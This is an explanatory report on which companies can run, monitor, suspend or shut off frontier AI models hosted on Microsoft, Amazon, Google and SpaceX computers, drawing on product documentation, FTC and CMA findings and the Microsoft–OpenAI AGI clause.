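# Who can stop a frontier AI model that runs on another company's cloud: control rights in the Microsoft, Amazon, Google and SpaceX compute agreements

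## How one company's model runs on another company's computers

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both train and run their models largely on other companies' computers. Most of their suppliers are cloud companies, which build data centres and rent out the computers inside. These are Microsoft (Azure), Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS) and Google (Google Cloud). SpaceX, the rocket company, also rents computing capacity to Anthropic. Some of these suppliers own shares in the AI companies they supply, and the three cloud companies resell the models to their own customers.

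The contracts behind this arrangement divide the rights to run the model, sell access to it, keep a copy and shut it off, which one company would normally hold. In this report, the lab is the model's developer and the host is the company whose data centres run it. Which of them could take a model offline depends a good deal on how a user's request reaches it, and requests can usually reach a popular model by several routes.

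### What a model needs in order to run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. To train a model, the lab runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Serving the model, which engineers also call inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. In an explanation of its AI security, Microsoft says models "are just software", running in virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware) and answering through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another.

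The two activities differ hugely in scale. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Serving takes about 2 × N operations for each token. Take an invented model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training data. Training it comes to 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,800 years, so the lab would use something like 50,000 chips for a month. A thousand-token answer from the same model needs 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, which is two seconds of one chip's arithmetic. (Many real models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which brings both figures down.)

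At one byte per weight, the invented model takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive but not in the memory of one AI chip. A current high-end chip holds roughly 0.3 terabytes, so the model has to be split across at least four chips, and in practice more, because they also need room for the conversations in progress. Models are therefore served on tightly linked groups of chips. For example, Microsoft says Claude on Azure runs on Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems, connected by a fast network called InfiniBand.

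Training a frontier model takes a giant data centre, but a few machines can run one copy of it. Although serving hundreds of millions of people takes many more, anyone who has the weights and a modest number of suitable chips can run the model without the lab's help. Much of what the labs and hosts bargain over follows from this.

Besides chips and weights, a working service needs electricity, cooling and serving software, which splits the model across chips, groups requests and streams the answers back. It also needs a cloud account, a separate area with its own passwords, permissions and bill. Whoever administers the account can start and stop its machines, copy files out and give other people access. The host runs the underlying system and can freeze any account. The account a model runs in is better evidence of who controls it than the brand on the product.

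Labs rent computers because building their own data centres would mean raising the money, finding the power and waiting for construction while competitors train on existing machines. Rental can also come with investment. In the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic deals, the labs received benefits including discounted computing and committed to spend much of the host's investment on the host's own cloud, according to the US Federal Trade Commission staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Labs can also reach the cloud's existing customers. A bank that already buys everything through Azure can add a model to its existing bill far more easily than it can approve a new supplier.

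### Lab-run services

The simplest route is a lab-run service, a product that the lab operates itself on rented machines. ChatGPT and Anthropic's own API are examples.

When someone types a question, the request goes to an internet address that the lab controls, where the lab's software checks the user's account and usage limits. Safety classifiers, smaller models that look for dangerous requests, scan the text. The software then picks a group of chips that has spare capacity and already holds the model's weights in memory. The chips generate the answer one token at a time, and the lab's software streams it back, measures usage for billing and stores what the lab's retention policy requires.

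All of this can happen on machines that the host owns, without the host doing any of it. The host keeps the power on, replaces broken parts and runs the layer of software that separates one tenant from the next. The lab can read the traffic. The host ordinarily can't, or at least doesn't, although it takes special hardware protection to lock the owner of a machine out of it completely. The weights belong to the lab and sit on the host's disks. To withdraw a model the lab changes a setting. The host has only blunter tools: it can freeze the lab's account or disconnect the machines. And if the lab has spread its service over several hosts, the loss of one leaves it short of capacity, with the product still up. (This is how cloud rental works in general. The contracts that would confirm it for each lab are mostly secret.)

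Labs also run some services that carry a cloud company's name. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic operates, but that customers log in to with their AWS credentials and pay for on their AWS invoice. AWS likewise tells customers that Anthropic processes the data, and does so outside the "AWS boundary", which marks the systems AWS takes responsibility for. The boundary is administrative, so it doesn't show whose chips run the service, and some of them may well be Amazon's.

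Google Cloud has an equivalent. Anthropic's product page *Claude on Google Cloud* lists an "Anthropic managed" version alongside a Google-managed one. In the Anthropic-managed version, Anthropic runs the model, but inference takes place on Google Cloud and Google bills the customer.

Microsoft's model catalogue, Foundry, takes this furthest. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes two hosting options. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs the model on Azure infrastructure and keeps retained prompts there, including those its safety systems have flagged for Anthropic staff to review. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", everything runs on what the company calls Anthropic infrastructure. Only some models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families are available under the Azure option. The strongest models, Claude Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos, are available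 only under the Anthropic option. A customer can therefore choose Claude Fable 5.2 from Microsoft's catalogue and pay Microsoft for it, while every prompt is processed on servers that Microsoft doesn't operate and may not own.

Microsoft states that Anthropic runs the inference, guarantees uptime and is the data processor (the company legally responsible for handling the customer's data on the customer's behalf). By contrast, the trade publication InfoQ (2026) noted that Microsoft itself runs OpenAI's models on the same cloud, and that European customers find those models easier to get past their compliance departments.

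A request to Claude in Foundry goes first to a Microsoft address, where Azure checks the customer's identity and subscription, and then to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic tells customers who need support to quote two tracking numbers, so that staff can find the request in both companies' systems. Either company can therefore stop the service alone, Microsoft by closing the Azure address or Anthropic by withdrawing the model. If Microsoft closed the address, Claude would still be available everywhere else.

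### Cloud-run services

On the second route, the lab gives the host a copy of the model, and the host runs it as one of its own services. The main examples are OpenAI's models on Azure, the Google-managed Claude on Google Cloud's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many labs.

AWS handles requests to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock without involving Anthropic's servers. A customer's program signs a request with AWS credentials and sends it to an AWS address, and AWS first checks the customer's data-retention setting. According to AWS's technical documentation page *Data retention*, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, work only for customers who have agreed to let AWS store and review their prompts; anyone who has chosen zero retention gets an error message. If the setting is right, the prompt goes to the model. AWS noted when it launched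 Fable 5 in June 2026 that a prompt that looks harmful goes instead to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, at the older model's price. The answer then goes back to the customer, and AWS bills for it.

AWS runs each lab's model on Amazon Bedrock in a separate "model deployment account" inside AWS that the lab can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* also states that inference happens only in an account that Bedrock owns and the labs can't enter. Mantle is the serving software beneath Bedrock, and all Bedrock models now run on it, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*.

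An older post on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum, gives some idea of how the weights get into Bedrock. A contributor quoted documentation in which each lab uploads its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock could call the models from there, but nothing could flow back to the lab. Another early account, AWS Community's *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture*, says the versions that customers train for themselves also end up in the deployment account. The mechanism has probably changed with the move to Mantle, but a lab that delivers a model to Bedrock still can't take it back out.

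AWS has tried to lock its own staff out too. It says the Mantle design aims to remove "any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data". That covers customers' prompts and the answers they receive, but not the model's weights. The design's description doesn't establish whether an AWS engineer could copy the weights.

Even for prompts, the promise has exceptions, and AWS has added to them. It used to state flatly that Bedrock stored nothing. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS now keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically. AWS sends none of this traffic to the labs.

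Anthropic demanded the change. It requires the retention and review as a condition of offering its most capable models at all, and AWS (2026) said at the launch of Fable 5.1 that the rules follow such models "wherever they're offered". According to AWS, Anthropic also decides which Claude customers may have an exemption. So although Anthropic can't see any prompts on Bedrock, it has dictated who must keep them and for how long. It can do this because a host that has a copy of this year's model still depends on the lab for next year's.

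Azure's service for OpenAI models works similarly. Microsoft tells customers in its data-privacy documentation that it hosts the models in its own Azure environment, that OpenAI can't see prompts or answers, and that the models don't interact with any service OpenAI operates, including ChatGPT. If that is right, neither an outage at OpenAI nor OpenAI closing its own API would by itself stop GPT on Azure. Microsoft's systems scan the traffic for abuse. Authorised Microsoft employees can review flagged material, one request at a time and with a manager's approval, unless the customer has an exemption. If the abuse is serious or repeated, Microsoft can slow down or suspend the customer's access.

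Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* explains that Google operates the Claude models on its cloud, bills customers and sets the usage limits. Google Cloud differs from Bedrock, however, in who can see the traffic. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, which also covers other companies' models despite its title, tells customers that they must agree to share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic because Anthropic requires it. Google logs every prompt to the models it classes as "Advanced AI" for up to 30 days, and both Google and the labs run automated checks on the logs. This class includes all versions of Claude Fable and several OpenAI families. Anthropic therefore can't see the traffic to a Claude model on Bedrock but can see it for the same model on Google Cloud, even though the host runs the servers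 in both cases.

Who decides when an old model retires is a good clue to who controls the service. Claude in Foundry follows Anthropic's schedule. Google sets its own dates for Google-managed Claude, and they can differ from Anthropic's. On Bedrock, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives that model an end-of-life date no earlier than 9 June 2027, after a wind-down of at least six months. These are commitments to customers and probably rest on some agreement with the lab, but they show which company's dates the customer has to track.

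### A copy inside the host's own products

In the third route, a host builds a lab's model into software it already sells. Some hosts do this under an IP licence that lets them use the lab's models, code or methods for their own purposes. FTC staff found terms of this kind in the partnerships they studied, including access to the labs' intellectual property and the chance to put the labs' models into the hosts' "existing products and tools".

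The best-known example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Excel and Outlook. When a user asks it to summarise a contract, Microsoft's software finds the document, checks that the user may open it, and combines the text and the request into a prompt. The software sends the prompt to an OpenAI model on machines that Microsoft runs, and the summary appears in Word. The user has no account with OpenAI and might not know that OpenAI made the model.

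The public evidence on how this works is thinner than for the other routes. kurtsh (2025), a blog on Microsoft products, discusses Copilot and the Azure OpenAI service together and quotes Microsoft's assurance that it runs the Azure service itself, separately from ChatGPT and OpenAI's API. It is reasonable to infer that prompts to the OpenAI models in Copilot also stay with Microsoft. The inference wouldn't hold for a product in which the host calls the lab's API like any other customer. Such a product may look the same to users, but the lab could cut it off immediately.

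Technically, this route resembles a cloud-run service, because the host has the weights, runs the servers and can read the traffic, subject to its promises to customers. The difference is whose product it is. On Bedrock, Amazon sells the lab's model under the lab's name, and the lab can ask Amazon to take it down. In Word, the model is one component of Microsoft's own product. The lab can't switch it off, and to stop Microsoft using it, the lab would have to rely on a term in the licence and possibly go to court.

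The table sorts the products by route. The last column is inferred from who operates what, because none of the companies publishes a list of who can stop which service.

| Product | Who runs the model | Who can read the traffic | Who can stop it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT; Anthropic's API | The lab | The lab | The lab, or the host by cutting off its machines |
| Claude Platform on AWS; Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the cloud company by closing its sign-in |
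| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, or Microsoft by closing the Azure address |
| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft, if flagged | Microsoft |
| Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock | AWS | AWS, if flagged | AWS |
| Google-managed Claude Fable 5 | Google | Google, if flagged; Anthropic receives data for abuse monitoring | Google |
| A licensed copy in the host's own software | The host | The host, within its promises to customers | The host |

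### Four kinds of control

A cloud company's "control" of a lab's model can mean at least four separate things, so people who say the company has control and people who say it doesn't can both be right.

The most basic kind of control is the physical ability to stop the model. Whoever runs the building can cut the power, and whoever runs the cloud account can shut down the account's machines. When the cloud host runs the model as a service, it can also stop accepting requests for that model, which is quick and doesn't affect anything else. This ability depends on engineering, and a contract neither creates nor removes it.

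The contract determines whether the host may use that ability. A host that cuts off service without a contractual right to do so is in breach. It may owe the lab damages, and a judge may order it to restore service. These remedies are a real deterrent, but they take time, and the model would be offline in the meantime.

A contract can give a party the right to suspend a service or to terminate it. Suspension cuts the service off temporarily while the contract stays in force. Termination ends the contract, either because one side has broken it or on notice, meaning that one side gives a warning and leaves after a set period without having to allege fault. What happened on Amazon Bedrock in June 2026 was close to a pure suspension. On 12 June the US government put Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, and AWS told customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" to both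 models for all users. Anthropic had to ask because it had no way into the deployment account. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), a copy of the status notice, preserves the wording, and Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried it the same day. Other Claude models kept running. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls, in a post quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Fable 5 was back on Bedrock the next day without a new agreement having to be negotiated first; *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, confirmed its return.

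Termination is slower to take effect and much harder to reverse. The lab has to find other machines and move its work to them, and the old host can rent the capacity to someone else. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, cites a contract in SpaceX's prospectus that costs $1.25 billion a month and is due to run until May 2029, though either side can cancel it. The contract is nominally for three years, but how much a lab can rely on it depends on the notice period.

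AWS, Microsoft and Google all publish terms that let them suspend a customer, such as a bank or a software firm, for misusing a model. This power over customers is not evidence that a host may suspend the lab that made the model. Any such right would be in the separate contract between the host and the lab, which is usually secret.

The third kind of control is the right to keep using the model, which normally comes from an IP licence. Unlike the first two kinds, it doesn't necessarily let a company stop anyone else from running the model, but a licensee with the weights on its own machines may be able to keep running it when others want it stopped. If the licence outlasts the hosting contract, the host can keep running its copy even if the two companies stop working together. The lab's consent may therefore not be enough to take a dangerous model offline everywhere.

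Investors can also influence whether a model runs. A shareholder with votes can help choose the directors, who choose the managers, who make that decision. Some investors also have a seat on the board, or a right to hear about major decisions before the company makes them. The FTC staff found such rights "to varying degrees" across the three partnerships. Shares don't always bring votes, and an investor with a large financial stake can have very little formal say, though the stake can still give it a reason to care and access to the company's managers. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon had put about $8 billion into Anthropic by June 2026 and committed up to $25 billion more. Amazon also hosts Claude and sells models that compete with it. But influence acts through people and meetings, so an alarmed director can call the chief executive but can't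 turn off the servers directly.

The big cloud companies tend to hold several of these four positions at once, which makes the positions easy to confuse. A hypothetical lab with four smaller partners, each holding one position, shows the differences. The first partner owns the data centre and has promised to keep the machines running until 2030 as long as the lab pays. It could cut the power at any time, but doing so while the lab was paying would breach the contract. The second is a bank that lent the money for the chips. If the lab misses its payments, the bank may order the chips switched off, but it has no access to the building and must ask the first partner to do it. The third is a software firm with a permanent licence and a copy of the weights on its own computers. It can't interfere with the lab's service, and its own copy would keep working if that service closed. The fourth is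 an investment fund with a tenth of the votes and a seat on the board. It can argue for taking the model down, but the other voters can overrule it.

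## What US and UK regulators found in the contracts

Two competition regulators have used legal powers to read some of the secret contracts between labs and hosts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did so for its staff study of January 2025, which covered the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, issued decisions on the same three partnerships. Both regulators were examining whether the big cloud companies were gaining too much power in the AI market, so their findings bear only indirectly on who could take a model offline.

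### The FTC's orders and the redactions

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information within 45 days. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies had to provide every agreement in each partnership, including side letters, and evidence of how far each company influenced its partner's decisions, including those on the "discontinuation of products and services". That would cover withdrawing a model, so the FTC may well hold documents on who had a say in it. The public version of the study contains no finding on this, though one may have been redacted.

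Staff redacted the study heavily to protect the companies' trade secrets, blacking out some passages and making others anonymous. Many findings concern "at least one partnership" of the three, and a reader can tell which one only if the companies had already disclosed the term. In a summary of the study, the FTC's technology staff quoted a host's complaint that a few large customers were hoarding scarce chips because they got steep discounts. The size of the discounts and what the customers were buying are both missing.

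### What the hosts had bargained for

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the host's senior executives consult with or advise the lab. They also found that one host had a right to give input on a subject the staff redacted, and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. The staff cautioned that hosts had used such rights to differing degrees. Advance notice would give a host time to object before a lab withdrew a model, but not the power to block the withdrawal.

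Other terms dealt with where the lab could sell. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively had to keep the models on the host's cloud level with those on its own API. It couldn't release a new model itself before the host had it, or keep a substantially better one back for its own customers. Staff discussed this as a matter of competition, but a clause like that could also affect withdrawals. A lab that pulled a model from the host's cloud while still selling it directly might be in breach, whereas a lab that pulled the model everywhere would be treating both channels alike. (The wording is secret, so this is an inference, and the contract may well have an exception for safety or legal orders.)

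Staff relied on press reports and company announcements for the size of the labs' spending commitments. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $4 billion on AWS. Google had invested about $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, but the only public figure for OpenAI's commitment in return was "billions".

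A lab that walks away from a spending commitment may still owe the money, but the commitment doesn't by itself give the host a right to switch anything off. One host described its own risk as small in internal papers, because it could resell the computers or use them itself if the lab ran out of funds. That option would also reduce a host's losses if a lab left for any other reason, at least while chips are scarce.

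The findings on access to the technology matter more for who could keep a model running. In multiple partnerships, hosts had access to core intellectual property such as models, training methods and source code, and in certain cases they could test or commercialise it. One host saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At least one partnership also placed employees of one company inside the other, and a respondent called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. A company that has learned to train and repair a model in this way is better able to carry on without the lab than one that has only the weights.

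Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same point publicly in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". FTC staff quoted the interview in their study. The remark is good evidence of what Microsoft believed its IP licence allowed, but Nadella was also reassuring customers and investors during a crisis, and the remark doesn't establish the licence's exact terms.

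Hosts also received a lot of confidential business information. At least one could see customer counts for its partner's own API, and one followed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract explicitly required the lab to share financial and performance data. One host called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into what AI infrastructure would need, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Staff worried that hosts would use this information to build competing products. It would also help a host estimate how badly a cut-off would hurt the lab, and therefore how much leverage it would gain by threatening one.

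### What might outlast a deal, and Ferguson's objection

FTC staff thought restrictions on working with other cloud companies could hold a lab back "even after the partnerships have ended". They didn't identify a clause that would do this or explain what would happen to a host's copy of the weights when a partnership ended.

Staff gave specific reasons why moving between clouds is difficult. Amazon and Google design AI chips that are available only on their own clouds, and software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. Staff found a December 2020 change to OpenAI's public code labelled "move to azure", and concluded that the migration was still going on 17 months after the agreement. A single edit to an old model's published code is weak evidence for that. But if a move takes close to that long, a lab that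 relies on one host would need far more than a few weeks' notice of termination.

All five FTC commissioners voted to let staff publish the study, according to the agency's announcement, but two objected to part of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, welcomed the description of the partnerships but dissented from the section on their possible consequences. The study had taken less than a year and covered only three partnerships, and staff had disclaimed any analysis of the effects on competition. Ferguson therefore thought they shouldn't have speculated about the future, and advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism".

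In the same statement, Ferguson warns against rushing to regulate and against letting the cloud companies control AI developers to blunt a competitive threat. The objection matters here because the remark about restrictions outlasting a partnership comes from the disputed section. The findings on consultation, parity and access to models come from outside that section and rest on the companies' own documents, which Ferguson considered valuable.

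### Material influence and de facto control

The CMA had to answer a narrower legal question. Under the UK's Enterprise Act 2002, it can review a deal as a merger only if two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", which can happen without one buying the other. The deal must also be large enough in the UK. In 2024, either the target needed UK turnover above £70 million, or the two businesses together had to supply at least 25% of some product or service there.

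UK law recognises three levels of control, which the CMA explained most fully in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The lowest is material influence, the ability to materially influence another company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice without a controlling interest. The highest is a controlling interest. "Policy" means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals.

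If a host could talk a lab out of one product launch by hinting that new chips might arrive late, that might amount to material influence. De facto control would require the host to be able to decide the lab's commercial plans more generally. The CMA acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between the two. It looks at shareholder votes, board seats, supply contracts and funding together. With AI companies, it asks in particular whether the lab depends on the other company so heavily that the other company can steer it.

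A company that moves up a level of control can trigger a new review, even if the CMA can no longer review the original deal. The outcome of the Microsoft case depended on this rule.

### The two Anthropic decisions

The CMA decided the Amazon case first, in September 2024, and published its reasons as *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). By then Amazon had invested $4 billion, in notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Anthropic used AWS as its primary cloud provider, though not its only one, and had committed to offering its models on Bedrock long term. Amazon could also use those models in its own services under a non-exclusive licence. It had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and to raise concerns about them. At least one further right is redacted entirely.

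Amazon denied that any of this gave it material influence over Anthropic. The CMA never decided the question because it lacked jurisdiction. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied a quarter. The agency noted only that rights of this kind could in principle contribute to a finding of material influence.

In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), issued that November, the CMA did decide the question of material influence, finding that Google had none over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no seat on Anthropic's board. Like Amazon, it had a right to consult with and advise management, under a side letter from October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry, so the announced terms of such a deal may not be all of them. Other investors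 had the same or similar rights, and their interests could differ from Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google in practice.

Anthropic also had alternatives to Google, since it bought computing from Amazon too, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. Google and Anthropic staff were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters. The CMA added that the computing, distribution and funding agreements did not give Google material influence in other ways, such as by requiring its consent to a course of action. This is the clearest statement in any of the three decisions that a host lacked a veto, although it concerns commercial policy in general and the contracts as they stood in 2024.

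### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA began examining Microsoft's partnership in December 2023 because of events at OpenAI the month before. On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly promised jobs to any who came. By the evening of 21 November Altman had his old job back and most of the board was leaving.

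Altman's return raised the possibility that Microsoft, OpenAI's cloud host, had reversed a decision by the board that legally controlled the lab. After reading the internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice before publicly announcing Altman's dismissal, and had little direct contact with it afterwards. OpenAI's executives and staff had put pressure on the board themselves. Still, the CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help. Microsoft had no vote or seat on the board, and influenced events mainly by offering jobs.

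Microsoft's formal rights over OpenAI's management were weak, given that it was OpenAI's largest investor. Its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. It once had the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board but never used it, and the 2023 contracts no longer included it. From December 2023 it could send a non-voting observer to the board, but it gave up that right in July 2024.

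Microsoft's position as a supplier was much stronger. For years OpenAI had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft and host its models only on Azure, even as its need for chips grew rapidly. The CMA found that this gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure". Microsoft also held certain consent rights over OpenAI's commercial activities and an exclusive licence to its intellectual property, with exceptions that included artificial general intelligence. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a third company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration never happened, but the third company still built its product with OpenAI's API. Microsoft apparently did not object when OpenAI wanted to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices.

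The CMA questioned the companies' account of these powers. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it made a different submission that described some kind of power Microsoft held over five "critical inputs". The published text omits both the power and the inputs. The companies had also made a joint point about the consent rights that seems to have conflicted with their internal documents, but the point is redacted.

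In March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI had found new investors, a line of credit from a group of banks and business partners of its own choosing. In January 2025 Microsoft had also loosened its exclusivity, keeping only a right of first refusal on most new capacity, although it remained the sole host for OpenAI's API. Microsoft conceded that it had held material influence since 2019, but too much time had passed for the CMA to review how it gained that influence. The CMA could have reviewed a later move to de facto control, but it found that none had occurred. It stressed that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

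TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that some critics argued government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have shaped the outcome. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) looks odd because the CMA formally launched the inquiry on 4 March 2025 and decided the next day, but it had been collecting evidence for more than a year by then. Its published reasons give considerable weight to the January changes and neither confirm nor rule out that government pressure played a part.

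### Influence over policy and the power to stop a model

The CMA's tests measure whether one company can influence another's strategy, not whether it is physically able or contractually entitled to cut off a service. So Google's lack of material influence over Anthropic didn't prevent Google from closing Claude on its own cloud platform. Microsoft has a high degree of influence over OpenAI, but that doesn't establish that it could lawfully suspend OpenAI's computing.

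The evidence is also old. The companies' answers to the FTC end in September 2024, and the CMA's latest information is from early 2025. Microsoft and OpenAI have since renegotiated twice, and Amazon and Google agreed new investments in Anthropic in 2026. Neither regulator examined SpaceX, or Microsoft as a host for Claude. Their findings are therefore best treated as a record of what hosts could obtain in 2023 and 2024, when labs had fewer suppliers to choose from. A term from that period may still be in force, but a later document would be needed to show it.

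The CMA passage that bears most directly on whether Microsoft could cut off OpenAI's computing is partly redacted. In a footnote about a Microsoft strategy paper of August 2023, the CMA wrote that Microsoft was "in a position to" do something to the supply of computing to OpenAI, but what it could do is redacted. The missing words could be "cut off the", "prioritise the" or "increase the".

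## Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2024: the original AGI clause

The exclusive licence that the CMA examined had an exception for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most of the work people do. The exception dates from Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, in July 2019. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology commercially until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. The companies changed the test in 2023. In October 2025 they added an expert panel to check the board's decision, and in April 2026 they dropped the clause.

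For most of that time, outsiders knew the clause only from leaks and a few lines in company announcements. The 2019 contract became public in spring 2026 through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued the lab, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The case also brought out private messages between Microsoft and OpenAI executives, and sworn testimony from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. This evidence is selective. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the documents before the trial, pointed out that Musk's side had filed the latest batch to support its own claims.

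### The 2019 contract

In its early years OpenAI changed clouds fairly easily. It started on AWS and moved to Microsoft's Azure in 2016, after Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing. In 2017 Microsoft refused to supply the servers for a project to beat professional players at the video game Dota 2, so OpenAI went to Google for them. In early 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, complained in an email that OpenAI was treating his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable AI chips.

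In 2019, Microsoft paid $1 billion for a stake in OpenAI's new for-profit arm, with rights to up to $20 billion in profits. A separate Joint Development and Collaboration Agreement covered the technology. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers outlined the agreement's main terms in a January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft would build a supercomputer to train OpenAI's models and be the exclusive cloud supplier to both the for-profit arm and the non-profit that controlled it. Microsoft also got an exclusive one-year licence to commercialise one OpenAI model, which OpenAI couldn't make open source during that year.

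Microsoft had broad hosting rights from the start but only a narrow licence. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, told Fortune (2019) that the lab had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that licensing was meant to fund its work on AGI. OpenAI announced at the time that it intended to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, seems to have cared more about the hosting. She wrote to colleagues that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure.

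techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a copy of a notice in The Verge, gives the definition from the 36-page contract. AGI is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had used nearly the same words in its 2018 charter. They work well enough as a statement of purpose, but they make a poor contractual test. Two lawyers could argue for years over how much autonomy is high autonomy, whether "most" work means most jobs or most wages, and whether a system has to do the work or only be able to.

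OpenAI's board had sole authority to settle those questions, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. This was the non-profit's board. techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a copy of The Verge's list of exhibits, quotes a 2018 draft of the terms for investors in the for-profit arm. Under that draft, the directors' duties ran "exclusively to the Nonprofit", and investors were to bear in mind that money might not mean much after AGI. If the final terms were similar, Microsoft had agreed that directors who owed it no duty could end its access to the next generation of models.

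Neither the judge's outline nor The Verge's notice mentions any terms on safety or termination. They therefore don't settle how much warning Microsoft had to give before it stopped hosting OpenAI, or whether OpenAI could recall a licensed model it had come to think was dangerous.

A recall right would soon have mattered, because Microsoft had its own copy of a frontier model by the autumn of 2020. That September, it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. Musk complained publicly that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, and Altman replied by text the next month: "We gave MSFT a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products". He added, correctly, that OpenAI could still offer the model through its own API, which was Musk's concern. But once Microsoft had a copy, OpenAI could no longer take the model offline everywhere just by closing that API.

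### Wider rights and a $100 billion test

Microsoft agreed to invest another $2 billion in OpenAI in March 2021 and another $10 billion in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both times, the companies amended their collaboration agreement so that Microsoft would build more supercomputers and receive broader rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. Azure remained OpenAI's exclusive cloud throughout.

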